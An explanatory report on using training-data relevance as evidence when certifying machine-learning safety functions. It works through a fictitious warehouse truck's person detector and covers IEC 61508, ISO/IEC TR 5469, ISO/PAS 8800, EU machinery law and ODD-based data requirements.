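# Training-Data Relevance as Evidence in the Safety Certification of Industrial Machine Learning

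## Why the safety of a learned component depends on its training data

Factories and warehouses have long relied on automatic protective systems, such as a light curtain that halts a press when a hand breaks the beam. Engineers write down what such a system must do and build it, and an independent assessor then checks it against the written requirements. With machine learning, a developer supplies examples instead of rules, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the examples. This method suits tasks that nobody knows how to put into rules, such as recognising a person in a camera image. But because the component's behaviour comes from the examples, an assessor cannot judge it without asking where they came from and how closely they resemble the conditions in which the machine will work. This resemblance, in the respects that affect safety, is called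 training-data relevance.

The example here is a fictitious automated truck that carries pallets through a warehouse. It has a forward-facing camera and a learned detector that stops the truck when a person is in its path. All figures given for the truck are also invented.

### Functional safety and two kinds of failure

Stopping the truck is a safety function, meaning an action that brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, when a given hazard arises. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. It does not include a steel barrier along a walkway, which protects people without having to respond to anything. The general standard in the field is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when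 the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

No valve opens every time, so IEC 61508 grades the dependability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own band of risk reduction. The last column of the table restates each band as a chance of failure per encounter. An encounter, which the standards call a demand, is one occasion when the safety function is needed.

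| Level | Factor by which the function reduces the risk | Equivalent chance of failure per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | more than 10, up to 100 | 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | more than 100, up to 1,000 | 1 in 100 down to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100,000 |

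Suppose a hazard would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function with a risk-reduction factor of 80, which lies in the SIL 1 band, lengthens the interval to about 800 years. The last column suits functions that seldom have to act. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets the limit at once a year. For functions that act more often, engineers state the target as failures per hour.

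Standards distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures because engineers control them differently. A random hardware failure comes from the wear or chance breakdown of a physical part. Nobody can predict when one relay will stick, but large numbers of relays fail at a fairly steady rate, so an engineer can add up the rates of all the parts and fit a second channel to cover for the first. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in design, manufacture or procedure, and it recurs in the same circumstances until somebody removes the cause. If a programmer types 26 bar where the specification has 2.6, the valve will stay shut on every vessel with that program, and a second copy of the program will repeat the mistake. Engineers can't look up a failure rate for such mistakes, so the standards call for disciplined development, with written requirements, reviews and tests that grow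 stricter as the SIL rises.

The specification is a large source of such problems. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) traced control-system incidents to the phase of work in which each began. Someone had tried to write down the requirements for these systems, yet by the IEC overview's tally, 44% of the 34 incidents began in the specification and only 15% in design and implementation. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, but HSE still considered the findings valid when it reissued the booklet.

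### Examples in place of a specification

Supervised learning is the most common form of machine learning in such components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of pairs, each an input *x* with its correct output *y*, and an unknown function *f* that connects the two. The aim is to find another function, *h*, that comes close to *f*. For the truck, *x* is a camera image and *y* is the position of each person in it, which a human annotator has marked with a box. The model starts with largely arbitrary internal numbers, called parameters. It produces an output for a training image, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the annotator's answer, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes through the images, the parameters hold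 whatever the model has learned.

Low loss on the training images proves little, since a model could achieve it by memorising them. Developers therefore keep some labelled images back and test the finished model on those. They are looking for generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs the model has not met before. The weak point is where the held-back images come from. Usually it is the same cameras in the same building during the same weeks, and a good score then shows that the model can handle more of the same. (Engineers from the two fields also misunderstand each other over the word "validation". In machine learning it means a check during training that the model is settling down. In functional safety it means showing that the system meets its safety purpose.)

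No one in this process writes down what a person looks like. A high-definition frame contains more than six million numbers, and no engineer could specify which combinations should trigger a stop. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), concludes that the selection of training data takes the place of a formal specification. One result is a loss of traceability. In conventional software, an assessor can trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and test those lines separately. With a learned component, adding a thousand images of people behind racking to address one hazard has an uncertain effect on that hazard and may also disturb the model's behaviour in other situations.

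The Bureau of Indian Standards text also contains the sentence "What is not in the data cannot be learned." Taken literally, this is too strong, because models can handle images that match no training example. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the assumption behind this ability, which is that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. The assumption often holds, but no dataset contains every possible input, so the specification by example always has gaps, and the assumption helps least where the gaps are widest. An assessor would do better to read the sentence as a rule about evidence: where data is missing, they should not rely on good behaviour until someone has tested it.

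Suppose the truck's training images show people standing and walking but nobody kneeling. A warehouse worker kneels to reach a low shelf. The camera delivers a sharp picture, the certified processor executes every instruction correctly, and the code contains no bug, but the model outputs "no person". This is a systematic failure because it has a fixed cause that only a design change can remove, which here means adding new images and retraining the model. Running the same model on a second processor would not catch the error, because it would produce the same output.

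The self-tests that detect a dead sensor would detect no fault either. In an example from outside industry, *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested person detectors for search-and-rescue drones on 300 real night images containing 759 people. The detectors had been trained on clear daylight pictures, and the system found two of the people. An operator cannot notice such a failure, because a frame containing undetected people produces the same output as an empty one.

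These failures still look random to an observer because the images arrive by chance, even though the model gives the same answer to the same image every time. The observer therefore sees something like a failure rate. Treating it like a relay's failure rate can be misleading, because a relay's rate also varies with heat and vibration, but a detector's miss rate can depend on anything the camera sees.

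### What makes training data relevant

Paterson and colleagues define data relevance as how well the data represents the operating environment and the system that will contain the component. They treat accuracy, balance and completeness as separate properties. The system matters because photographs from the right warehouse, taken at eye level on a worker's phone, may be poor training data for a camera mounted at knee height behind a scratched cover.

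Relevance is easily confused with other merits of a dataset, such as size and label accuracy. A dataset of ten million street scenes is large but may contain no pallet racking. If an annotator missed every tenth person in images from the truck's own aisles, the data would be highly relevant but badly labelled.

Coverage and representativeness are closer to relevance. Both require a description of the operating environment, the real conditions in which the machine works. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the conditions in which the component should work. Coverage is the share of conditions in the ODD for which the dataset holds examples. Representativeness is how closely the frequency of conditions in the dataset matches their frequency in the operating environment. A dataset with 50,000 images of bright aisles and five of dim ones covers both conditions but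 badly misrepresents a site where most aisles are dim. A more representative dataset is not always better for training. A model trained on natural frequencies tends to do worst on rare cases, so developers may deliberately collect far more images of people stepping out from behind a rack than any real shift would produce. A dataset can also have full coverage on paper but low relevance, for example if all its dim-aisle images come from a different camera in a different kind of building.

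The phrase "in the respects that affect safety" is the hard part of the definition, because people and models do not rely on the same features. The National Academies report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. A person comparing two datasets might well have ignored the snow. A list of single conditions also misses the effects of combining them. In experiments with computer-generated training images for industrial part detection, *The Power of Light* (2026) reports detection rates for one part of 65.5% and 71.3% in low light with an empty background, but 11.3% in low light with a cluttered factory background. With the same camera and cluttered background, the rates were 72.5% in medium light and 78.5% in high light, so clutter alone did not cause the drop.

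### Distribution shift and the dim aisles

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It has two forms, which need different remedies. In the first, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text calls data drift, the inputs change but the right answers do not. For example, winter darkens the loading bay or the workers get new jackets, but the model should still identify them as people. In the second, which the text calls concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. Suppose the truck's model also classifies whether a person is far enough away for the truck to keep moving, and the warehouse then raises the truck's speed. Someone six metres ahead, whom the model correctly classed as distant last month, now requires an immediate stop, although the image is identical. Comparing old and new images would not reveal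 this error, because only the correct label has changed. Either form can develop after installation or be present on the first day.

Even a change in how often familiar conditions occur is enough to do damage. Let the truck's detector miss 0.1% of people in bright aisles and 2% in dim ones. The developer's test set is 90% bright and 10% dim, so the overall miss rate in the test is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.09% + 0.20% = 0.29%

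The customer's warehouse has older lighting, and 60% of the encounters there happen in dim aisles:

0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 2% = 0.04% + 1.20% = 1.24%

The same detector now misses roughly twelve people in 1,000 encounters, about four times the three expected from the test. The two underlying miss rates have not changed, and the hardware and code have no faults. In the SIL table, one miss in 345 falls in the SIL 2 band and one in 81 falls in SIL 1. The comparison is loose, since a busy truck meets people far more than once a year and a SIL requires much more than a good miss rate, but it gives a rough sense of the size of the error.

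The sum makes the developer's evidence look stronger than it is because it treats both miss rates as known. If the test set contained 1,000 people, only 100 of them stood in dim aisles, so the 2% miss rate there is based on two misses. The estimate for the customer's site depends mostly on this rate, which is the one the developer knows least well. A condition missing from the test set is a worse problem because it has zero weight in the sum. If the test set contains no kneeling workers, the detector could miss every kneeling worker at the site without any effect on the test result.

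### A laboratory-trained detector in a working warehouse

*Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents a case of this kind from a real warehouse. The researchers, at Amazon, wanted to inspect the forks of lifts that carry goods between floors without collecting and labelling new images at every site. They trained three detectors on 5,866 laboratory images and tested them on another 1,467 from the same laboratory. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds the parts of a fork without reporting parts that are absent. A separate program then used the spacing between the detected parts to decide whether the fork was damaged. Because the three laboratory scores were so close, the researchers expected similar results in the field. They then ran the detectors on 1,089 images from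 an operating warehouse.

| Detector | Mean average precision, laboratory | Accuracy of the damage verdict, warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.36% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.21% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.39% |

The detectors' scores differed by barely one percentage point in the laboratory but by ninety in the warehouse. The detector with the second-best laboratory score was wrong about nearly every warehouse image.

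The drop from 95.3% to 3.21% is not a like-for-like comparison because the two columns measure different things, and slightly misplaced boxes could make the spacing rule give the wrong verdict. For each detector, accuracy and false-positive rate add up to 100%, which implies that all the forks in the sample were sound, so the trial could measure false alarms but not missed damage. At one of the two lifts, the camera also had to move, which put two forks in each picture, and the results do not separate the effect of the new position from that of the new surroundings. Liu and colleagues credit Grounding DINO's success to its transformer design, which is newer than the convolutional design of the other two detectors. That is a reasonable guess, but three models are too few to confirm it. The study was an experiment, and fork inspection is not a safety function, but the results do establish that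 a laboratory test could not predict which detectors would work at the new site.

The nearest industrial evidence on detecting people is older. *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020) describes a cleaning robot that used a laser scanner to recognise humans. Its developers trained a classifier on data from a university atrium, then tested it in an airport, a warehouse and a supermarket, and found its ability to generalise "extremely limited". This was partly because the strength of the laser reflection was the most telling sign of a person in the training data, and warehouse workwear reflects differently from ordinary clothes. A crude hand-written rule, which accepted anything of roughly human size, generalised much better and found 92% of the people in the warehouse, although more than half of its detections there were false alarms.

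In night tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, two of three production cars did not slow down for a dummy wearing reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove the cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing, 167 times in all, varying the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. With the dummy in black and the crossing lit to the recommended level, a Mazda CX-5 slowed by 84% on average and a Honda CR-V by 39%. With reflective strips added to the dummy's limbs and joints, neither car slowed at all under any lighting. A Subaru Forester hit the dummy only once in 53 runs, so the task was feasible. Roadway workers wear similar strips on fluorescent material, and Kidd and Spivey leave the effect of that clothing to future research.

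The dummy in the IIHS standard test wears a black shirt and blue trousers, according to the institute's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), and Kidd and Spivey suspect that such fixed test figures encourage narrow design. They could not establish the cause, however. The study did not include the manufacturers' training data, and the sensors may also be partly responsible. In tests by AAA, the American motoring association, the rate of avoided night-time impacts rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's summary, *AAA*. But the effect at night of the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

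## What current standards and laws ask for

EU law sets out in general terms what a safe machine must achieve, and technical standards supply most of the engineering detail. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but when the European Commission lists one as harmonised, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IEC 61508 has no such status under any EU directive, according to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide by the consultancy Gofore, although manufacturers widely use it for complex safety electronics and software.

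### IEC 61508 in its 2010 edition

The software part of the current (second) edition sets no requirements for training data. IEC (2010) published it on 30 April 2010, before neural networks came to dominate image recognition. Its tables of software techniques mention artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults while a system runs, and they advise against it from SIL 2 upwards. That entry doesn't rule out machine learning for other purposes, such as detecting people, but nothing else in the standard fits a learned component either. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

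The gap matters because IEC 61508 lets a developer who meets all of its requirements claim the target failure rate, even though nobody has calculated the likelihood of systematic failures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the next edition's Part 1, contains the same rule. The rule is reasonable for the valve program with the mistyped pressure, because the requirements target the places where programmers make mistakes. But many of the detector's mistakes begin in the images, which no requirement covers.

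A lenient assessor might therefore accept a certified processor and well-tested code, treat the model's parameters as settings, and never look at the dataset, while a strict one might reject the detector because its behaviour has no written specification. Neither would give the developer credit for collecting better data.

### The third edition

IEC's national committees received the drafts of a third edition of IEC 61508 in February 2025. The final vote on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. In mid-November, the Genorma standards catalogue's IEC entry for Part 1 (2026) showed no voting result and still listed the 2010 edition as the published one. *Standards Development*, a web page from the 61508 Association, a British industry body, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

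According to the catalogue's list of main changes, the scope of Part 1 now clarifies the position of artificial intelligence, but the clarification refers to outside guidance and does not set data requirements. The IEC entry for Part 3 (2026), which covers software, mentions new requirements for regression testing. This means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken, which would be useful after retraining a model. Part 3 also gains an annex on software tools that developers use away from the machine. A training program is arguably such a tool, since it produces the parameters that the truck will run on, but confidence in the program would not extend to the images used to train the model.

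The list of changes includes a separate annex in Part 3 with guidance on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, this term refers to a general-purpose program that engineers configure with tables or parameters, such as a controller set up for a particular plant. The corresponding annex in the IEC draft of Part 3 (2025) was titled "Guidance for systems configured by application data". Nothing in the list connects the new annex with trained models, although "data driven" sounds like machine learning.

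The new edition largely avoids the term "artificial intelligence" and sorts software into three technology classes instead. They come from ISO/IEC TR 5469.

### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing safety standards can deal with it. Developers can build and review Class I technology using those standards alone. The standards only partly cover Class II technology, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods to cover the rest. For Class III technology, nobody yet knows what additional requirements and methods would be sufficient.

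A second scale, the usage level, describes the role of the technology. The truck examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | The detector that stops the truck |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make automatic decisions | A diagnostic model that reports a dirty lens |
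| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that writes the braking program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test scenes to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often the truck meets people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A pallet counter on a separate computer |

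The report then combines the two scales:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements suited to the level | No known methods that reduce the risk enough |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows learning only during development, so it would exclude a detector that kept adjusting itself in the warehouse. Learning may continue in use only at level D, where the technology cannot affect the safety function.

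The truck's detector is at level A1 because it is part of the safety system and stops the truck without human approval. Its class is harder to determine. TR 5469 allows different elements of one component to belong to different classes, and it assigns Class I to the ordinary program libraries that a neural network runs on. The trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III, and the boundary between these depends on whether suitable methods exist, not on any property of the model itself.

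The same network could therefore belong in Class II or Class III. If the developer sells the truck to one warehouse, with a fixed camera, measured lighting and a rule about workwear, the developer can list the conditions, collect images of each and test the model on them, so there is a fair argument for Class II. If the same truck is for sale to any warehouse in the world, the list of conditions has no obvious end, and Class III looks more accurate. TR 5469 offers no numerical test for choosing between the classes. Much therefore depends on the assessor's judgment, since a developer whose product is at level A1 has good reason to prefer Class II.

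A developer can also change the usage level. Many automated trucks stop on a signal from a certified laser scanner. If the scanner triggers the stop and the camera only slows the truck earlier, the detector could move to level C, provided that its failure would not raise the risk above the acceptable level. It would not meet that condition if the scanner could not detect a load or a limb overhanging its beam and the safety calculation relied on the camera to detect it.

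TR 5469 is a technical report, which the certification company Nemko describes as guidance without mandatory requirements. Its advice on data, including four questions that developers should ask about a dataset, is therefore not compulsory.

### What the drafts admit, and the missing specification

The 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1 would make part of this scheme a condition of the standard. Its scope includes Class I software, but it includes Class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. Class III appears only in a note, which allows developers to apply safety integrity levels to the *hardware* that runs software of any class.

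The note is correct but could mislead a buyer. A supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 2 processor running a Class III detector, although the SIL 2 grade does not measure whether the detector finds people.

The draft of Part 3 is less clear. BSI, Britain's national standards body, reproduces a scope sentence that applies the document to Class I and then, after a semicolon, names Classes II and III without a verb. The sentence could mean that the document covers those two classes or that they are left for separate treatment. Part 1's wording suggests separate treatment for Class III, but readers should not have to infer a standard's scope. IEC had marked both drafts as subject to change, and the catalogue entries from November 2026 do not reproduce the final wording on Class III.

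Much therefore depends on TS 22440, a three-part specification that a joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is preparing. According to BSI's notice of the original proposal, it is being written because the general functional-safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, says that Part 1 will contain requirements for use with existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, and BSI's notice for Part 3 lists examples of application.

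Part 3 is at the committee draft stage, in which national bodies comment on the text before a later vote. Serbia's standards institute records that the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Genorma's catalogue lists Part 1 (requirements) and Part 2 (guidance) as new projects in May 2024, but these entries are too old to show their current stage.

The public summaries of all three parts list properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, and do not mention data requirements. Part 1 may well contain some, since the specification covers machine learning in detail, but a developer planning a dataset in December 2026 cannot design to them because the specification is not yet for sale. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will admit Class II components on the basis of this unpublished companion document.

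### What industry can borrow from cars and data management

The car industry has detailed provisions on data in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers the whole life of a learned component, including the quality and completeness of its data. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

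*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside two other road-vehicle standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where the equipment works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. In a car, a detector's failure to detect a kneeling worker would usually count as a functional insufficiency. IEC 61508 does not make this distinction, so the truck's developer has to treat the same miss as a systematic failure.

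ISO/PAS 8800's approach to data centers on a dataset life cycle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists eight activities in this cycle: requirements, design, implementation, safety analysis, verification, validation, management and maintenance. Developers start with a safety requirement on the vehicle function and derive from it requirements for the AI component and then for the dataset.

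For the truck, the sequence might begin with a requirement to detect a kneeling person early enough to stop. This leads to a dataset requirement for images of kneeling people at the relevant distances. The dataset design then specifies the camera height, the range of lighting and the number of different people, and somebody takes and labels the images. Verification checks the dataset against its requirements. Validation checks whether a dataset that meets those requirements is suitable for its purpose, which it might not be if the requirements omit people on ladders.

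The safety analysis checks the dataset for insufficiencies at several of these stages and proposes remedies. Its results can change the specification, the collection plan or the tests. This helps because the first list of conditions is rarely complete. For example, a reviewer might notice that every kneeling person in the images faces the camera.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) agrees that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts attention from code to data and tools, but objects that the standard takes the AI component's performance targets as given. Someone must first convert an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the detector, and the paper argues that this conversion is not available for cars that drive themselves while a human stands by to take over. The conversion is probably easier for a warehouse truck, which has one site, a fixed top speed and a measurable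 stopping distance, but the truck's developer still has to supply the error rates.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers only AI in road vehicles, but according to BSI's summary of its scope, it can serve as a reference for AI elements outside the vehicle where their own field has no guidance. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) gives a worked example close to the truck's detector. It takes a learned object detector through the life cycle to an assurance argument, although it leaves out some of the requirements. An industrial developer can follow the same steps, but doing so would not earn a SIL.

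The second model, the ISO/IEC 5259 series, covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in any field. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, lists the series' six parts: an overview with terminology, quality measures, management requirements, a process framework, a governance framework and a framework for visualising data quality. Part 2 is the most useful for the truck because it treats relevance and representativeness as separate characteristics of a dataset and provides ways to measure them. Part 3 lets an auditor check whether an organisation manages its data in an orderly way.

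The ISO/IEC 5259 series leaves users to set the passing score for its data quality measures. A developer might report that 98% of the records in a dataset are complete, but the series does not specify what percentage SIL 1 or SIL 2 requires. The figure also would not show that the incomplete 2% are the images from the loading bay. The measures are best used as a common vocabulary for making claims about data, and the limits in those claims must come from the hazard analysis.

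The IET, a British engineering institution, also has advisory guidance on AI in functional safety, with a section on avoiding systematic errors due to data.

### How far the machinery standards go

Most machine builders spend more time with the machinery standards than with IEC 61508. ISO 12100 describes how to identify a machine's hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them. The truck's designer would follow it to consider who might be in the aisle, including someone kneeling, but it gives no method for checking whether a dataset contains such people.

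The companion report ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) explains how a risk assessment under ISO 12100 can take machine learning into account when the machine is designed to act within specific limits. It excludes machines whose learning is designed to take them beyond those limits. These limits concern what the machine is allowed to do. A truck can stay within its speed limit and its aisle and still fail to recognise a person, so meeting the report's condition provides no evidence about the detector.

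ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 cover the control systems that carry out safety functions. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), while ISO 13849 uses five performance levels, from *a* to *e*. Changes in the current edition of IEC 62061 include an extension to non-electrical technologies and a new functional safety plan (IEC, 2021). Both standards treat software mainly through rules for orderly development, like those in IEC 61508, and neither has requirements for training data.

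A calculation for the truck reveals how much this can leave out. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, asks for performance level *d* in the detection of people. In terms of hardware, this means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose the truck meets 20 people an hour at the customer's dim warehouse, where the detector misses 1.24% of them:

20 × 0.0124 = 0.248 misses per hour

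This is about one miss every four hours, or roughly 250,000 times the limit for the hardware. Many would hurt nobody, because people step aside. But each miss is a failure of the safety function, and a calculation based on the failure rates of the camera, processor and brakes would include none of these failures.

ISO 10218, a similar standard for industrial robots, specifies the protective functions they need and how dependable the control system must be, but it has no data requirements that would fill the gap. A robot builder who uses a learned detector to slow an arm near people has the same problem as the truck's developer.

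### The AI Act and its withdrawal from machinery

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, has the clearest legal wording on training data. Datasets for training, validation and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, they must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will be used. Developers' duties include documenting where the data came from and identifying gaps that would prevent compliance.

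For the truck, this would rule out using a dataset of sunny streets as evidence for a dim warehouse. However, the Act doesn't define how representative is "sufficiently" representative. It also applies the same wording to training and test data, although the two may need different shares of rare events. A sensible reading of "intended purpose" allows this difference, since the two datasets have different purposes, but a developer would be wise to write down the reasoning.

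Article 10 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as ERTICO, a transport-technology organisation, reports. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the move frees machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI, so in principle a manufacturer avoids a second conformity assessment.

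The obligations may return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission can now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under that regulation, according to the EU Council announcement reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the deadline as August 2028. The dates for the AI Act's remaining high-risk duties come from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

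| Date | Event | Consequence for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force | Article 10 will not apply directly |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 | New rules on software and self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone AI systems, such as those used in recruitment | None |
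| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products still in Section A | None |
| August 2028 | Deadline for the Commission to add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | Possible data requirements |

### Self-evolving behaviour under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is therefore the law that matters most for the truck. Under it, software can be a safety component. The regulation also requires an independent body to assess safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers of these products cannot declare conformity on their own assessment alone, even if they follow a harmonised standard.

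The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude the truck's detector because its parameters are fixed, or it could cover any behaviour that developed through training. The wording favours the narrower reading, since a frozen model doesn't evolve, but the rule's purpose favours the broader one, because a frozen model is as hard for an assessor to inspect as one that is still learning.

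Under the narrow reading of the undefined word, independent assessment would be optional for frozen models, which are the only models that TR 5469's scheme accepts in a safety function. A frozen detector could also fall outside the future data rules. The Commission's new power concerns systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and under the Act's 2024 test, a safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires an independent assessment.

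Even without Article 10, the Regulation requires some documentation of data. For autonomous machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the manufacturer's technical file must, where appropriate, describe the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation processes behind it. An authority can inspect this description, but a manufacturer could satisfy the wording by accurately describing an unsuitable dataset. The authority would then have to rely on the general duty to reduce risks to object to the dataset.

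Ståhl and Romani object that the 2026 changes leave workers in an uncertain position for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI-supported emergency brake fails to react to a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring that machinery with self-evolving behaviour be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and that the manufacturer ensure these records last for a year. But the records serve to prove conformity when a national authority asks for them, so they do little to help the driver. The duty also depends on the term "self-evolving", which is undefined.

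Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but such standards cannot create rights that the law does not provide. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing shortly before the Omnibus became law, advises that until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, take account of the state of science and technology. On that advice, a voluntary document such as ISO/PAS 8800 could still matter in court after an accident, if the injured worker's lawyer asks why the truck's developer ignored it.

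## Turning the operating environment and its hazards into data requirements

No machinery standard lists the images that the truck's developer has to collect, so the developer must work them out from the warehouse and its hazards. The University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, a page of guidance on robots, sets the goal of data that is "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment and scenarios. "Sufficiently" is hard to define, as it is in the AI Act. An engineer can make it concrete by describing the environment in an ODD, working out how the detector could contribute to an injury there, and writing a checkable requirement for each condition that could make the detector fail.

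### Describing the warehouse as an ODD

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which records how the parameters depend on one another, as a car's smallest possible turning circle depends on its speed. For the truck, the engineer walks the aisles with a light meter, watches two shifts at work and chooses five attributes of a person in the truck's path. The values given for these attributes are invented.

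| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Lighting | Bright (200 lux or more); dim (50 to 199 lux); very dim (10 to 49 lux); glare (sun or a lamp shining into the lens) |
| Clothing | Dark; light; high-visibility with reflective strips; hooded cold-store coat |
| Posture | Upright; bending; kneeling; lying |
| Occlusion | Up to 10% of the body hidden; 11 to 50%; 51 to 80% |
| Distance | Under 4 m; 4 to 8 m; over 8 and up to 12 m |

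The limits need reasons. The distance bands are based on the truck's stopping distance. At its top speed of 2 m/s, the truck covers 1 m in the half-second before the brakes take hold. Braking at 1 m/s² then takes another 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m. With a 1 m margin, the detector must have found the person by the time they are 4 m away, so stopping in time depends on detection in the band from 4 to 8 m. The nearest band still matters for people who step out from behind a rack, because even late braking makes the impact less severe.

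Together the attributes give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 576 combinations. Some may never occur, and excluding them saves work, but each exclusion is a factual claim about the site and needs evidence. The engineer first excludes cold-store coats in glare because the cold store has no outside doors, which removes 1 × 1 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. A shift leader then mentions that loaders walk straight from the cold store to the sunny loading bay in their coats, so the engineer restores all 36.

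The table covers light levels down to 10 lux and people up to 80% hidden, but lamps fail, and a full rack can hide someone completely. The developer therefore needs another safeguard for conditions beyond each limit. A light sensor can stop the truck below 10 lux, and a low speed limit at the aisle ends can help protect people whom no camera could see.

The detector's ODD also has to agree with the description of the whole truck. Christensen and colleagues quote an objective from the second issue of the AI guidance published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, that applicants should trace the learned component's parameters to those of the wider system. EASA has put a third issue out for consultation. Tracing helps because some conditions affect the detector indirectly. A ramp, for example, affects the motor and brakes but also tilts the camera, so a site with ramps would need a sixth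 attribute.

### From hazards to dangerous conditions

The main hazard is that the truck hits someone. The detector can contribute by missing the person, by placing them outside the truck's path or by detecting them too late. For each of these failures, the engineer checks which values in the table could cause it. Kneeling is an obvious candidate because a kneeling worker is small and roughly the shape of a carton. Reflective strips are another because they caused two of the cars in the IIHS night tests to fail.

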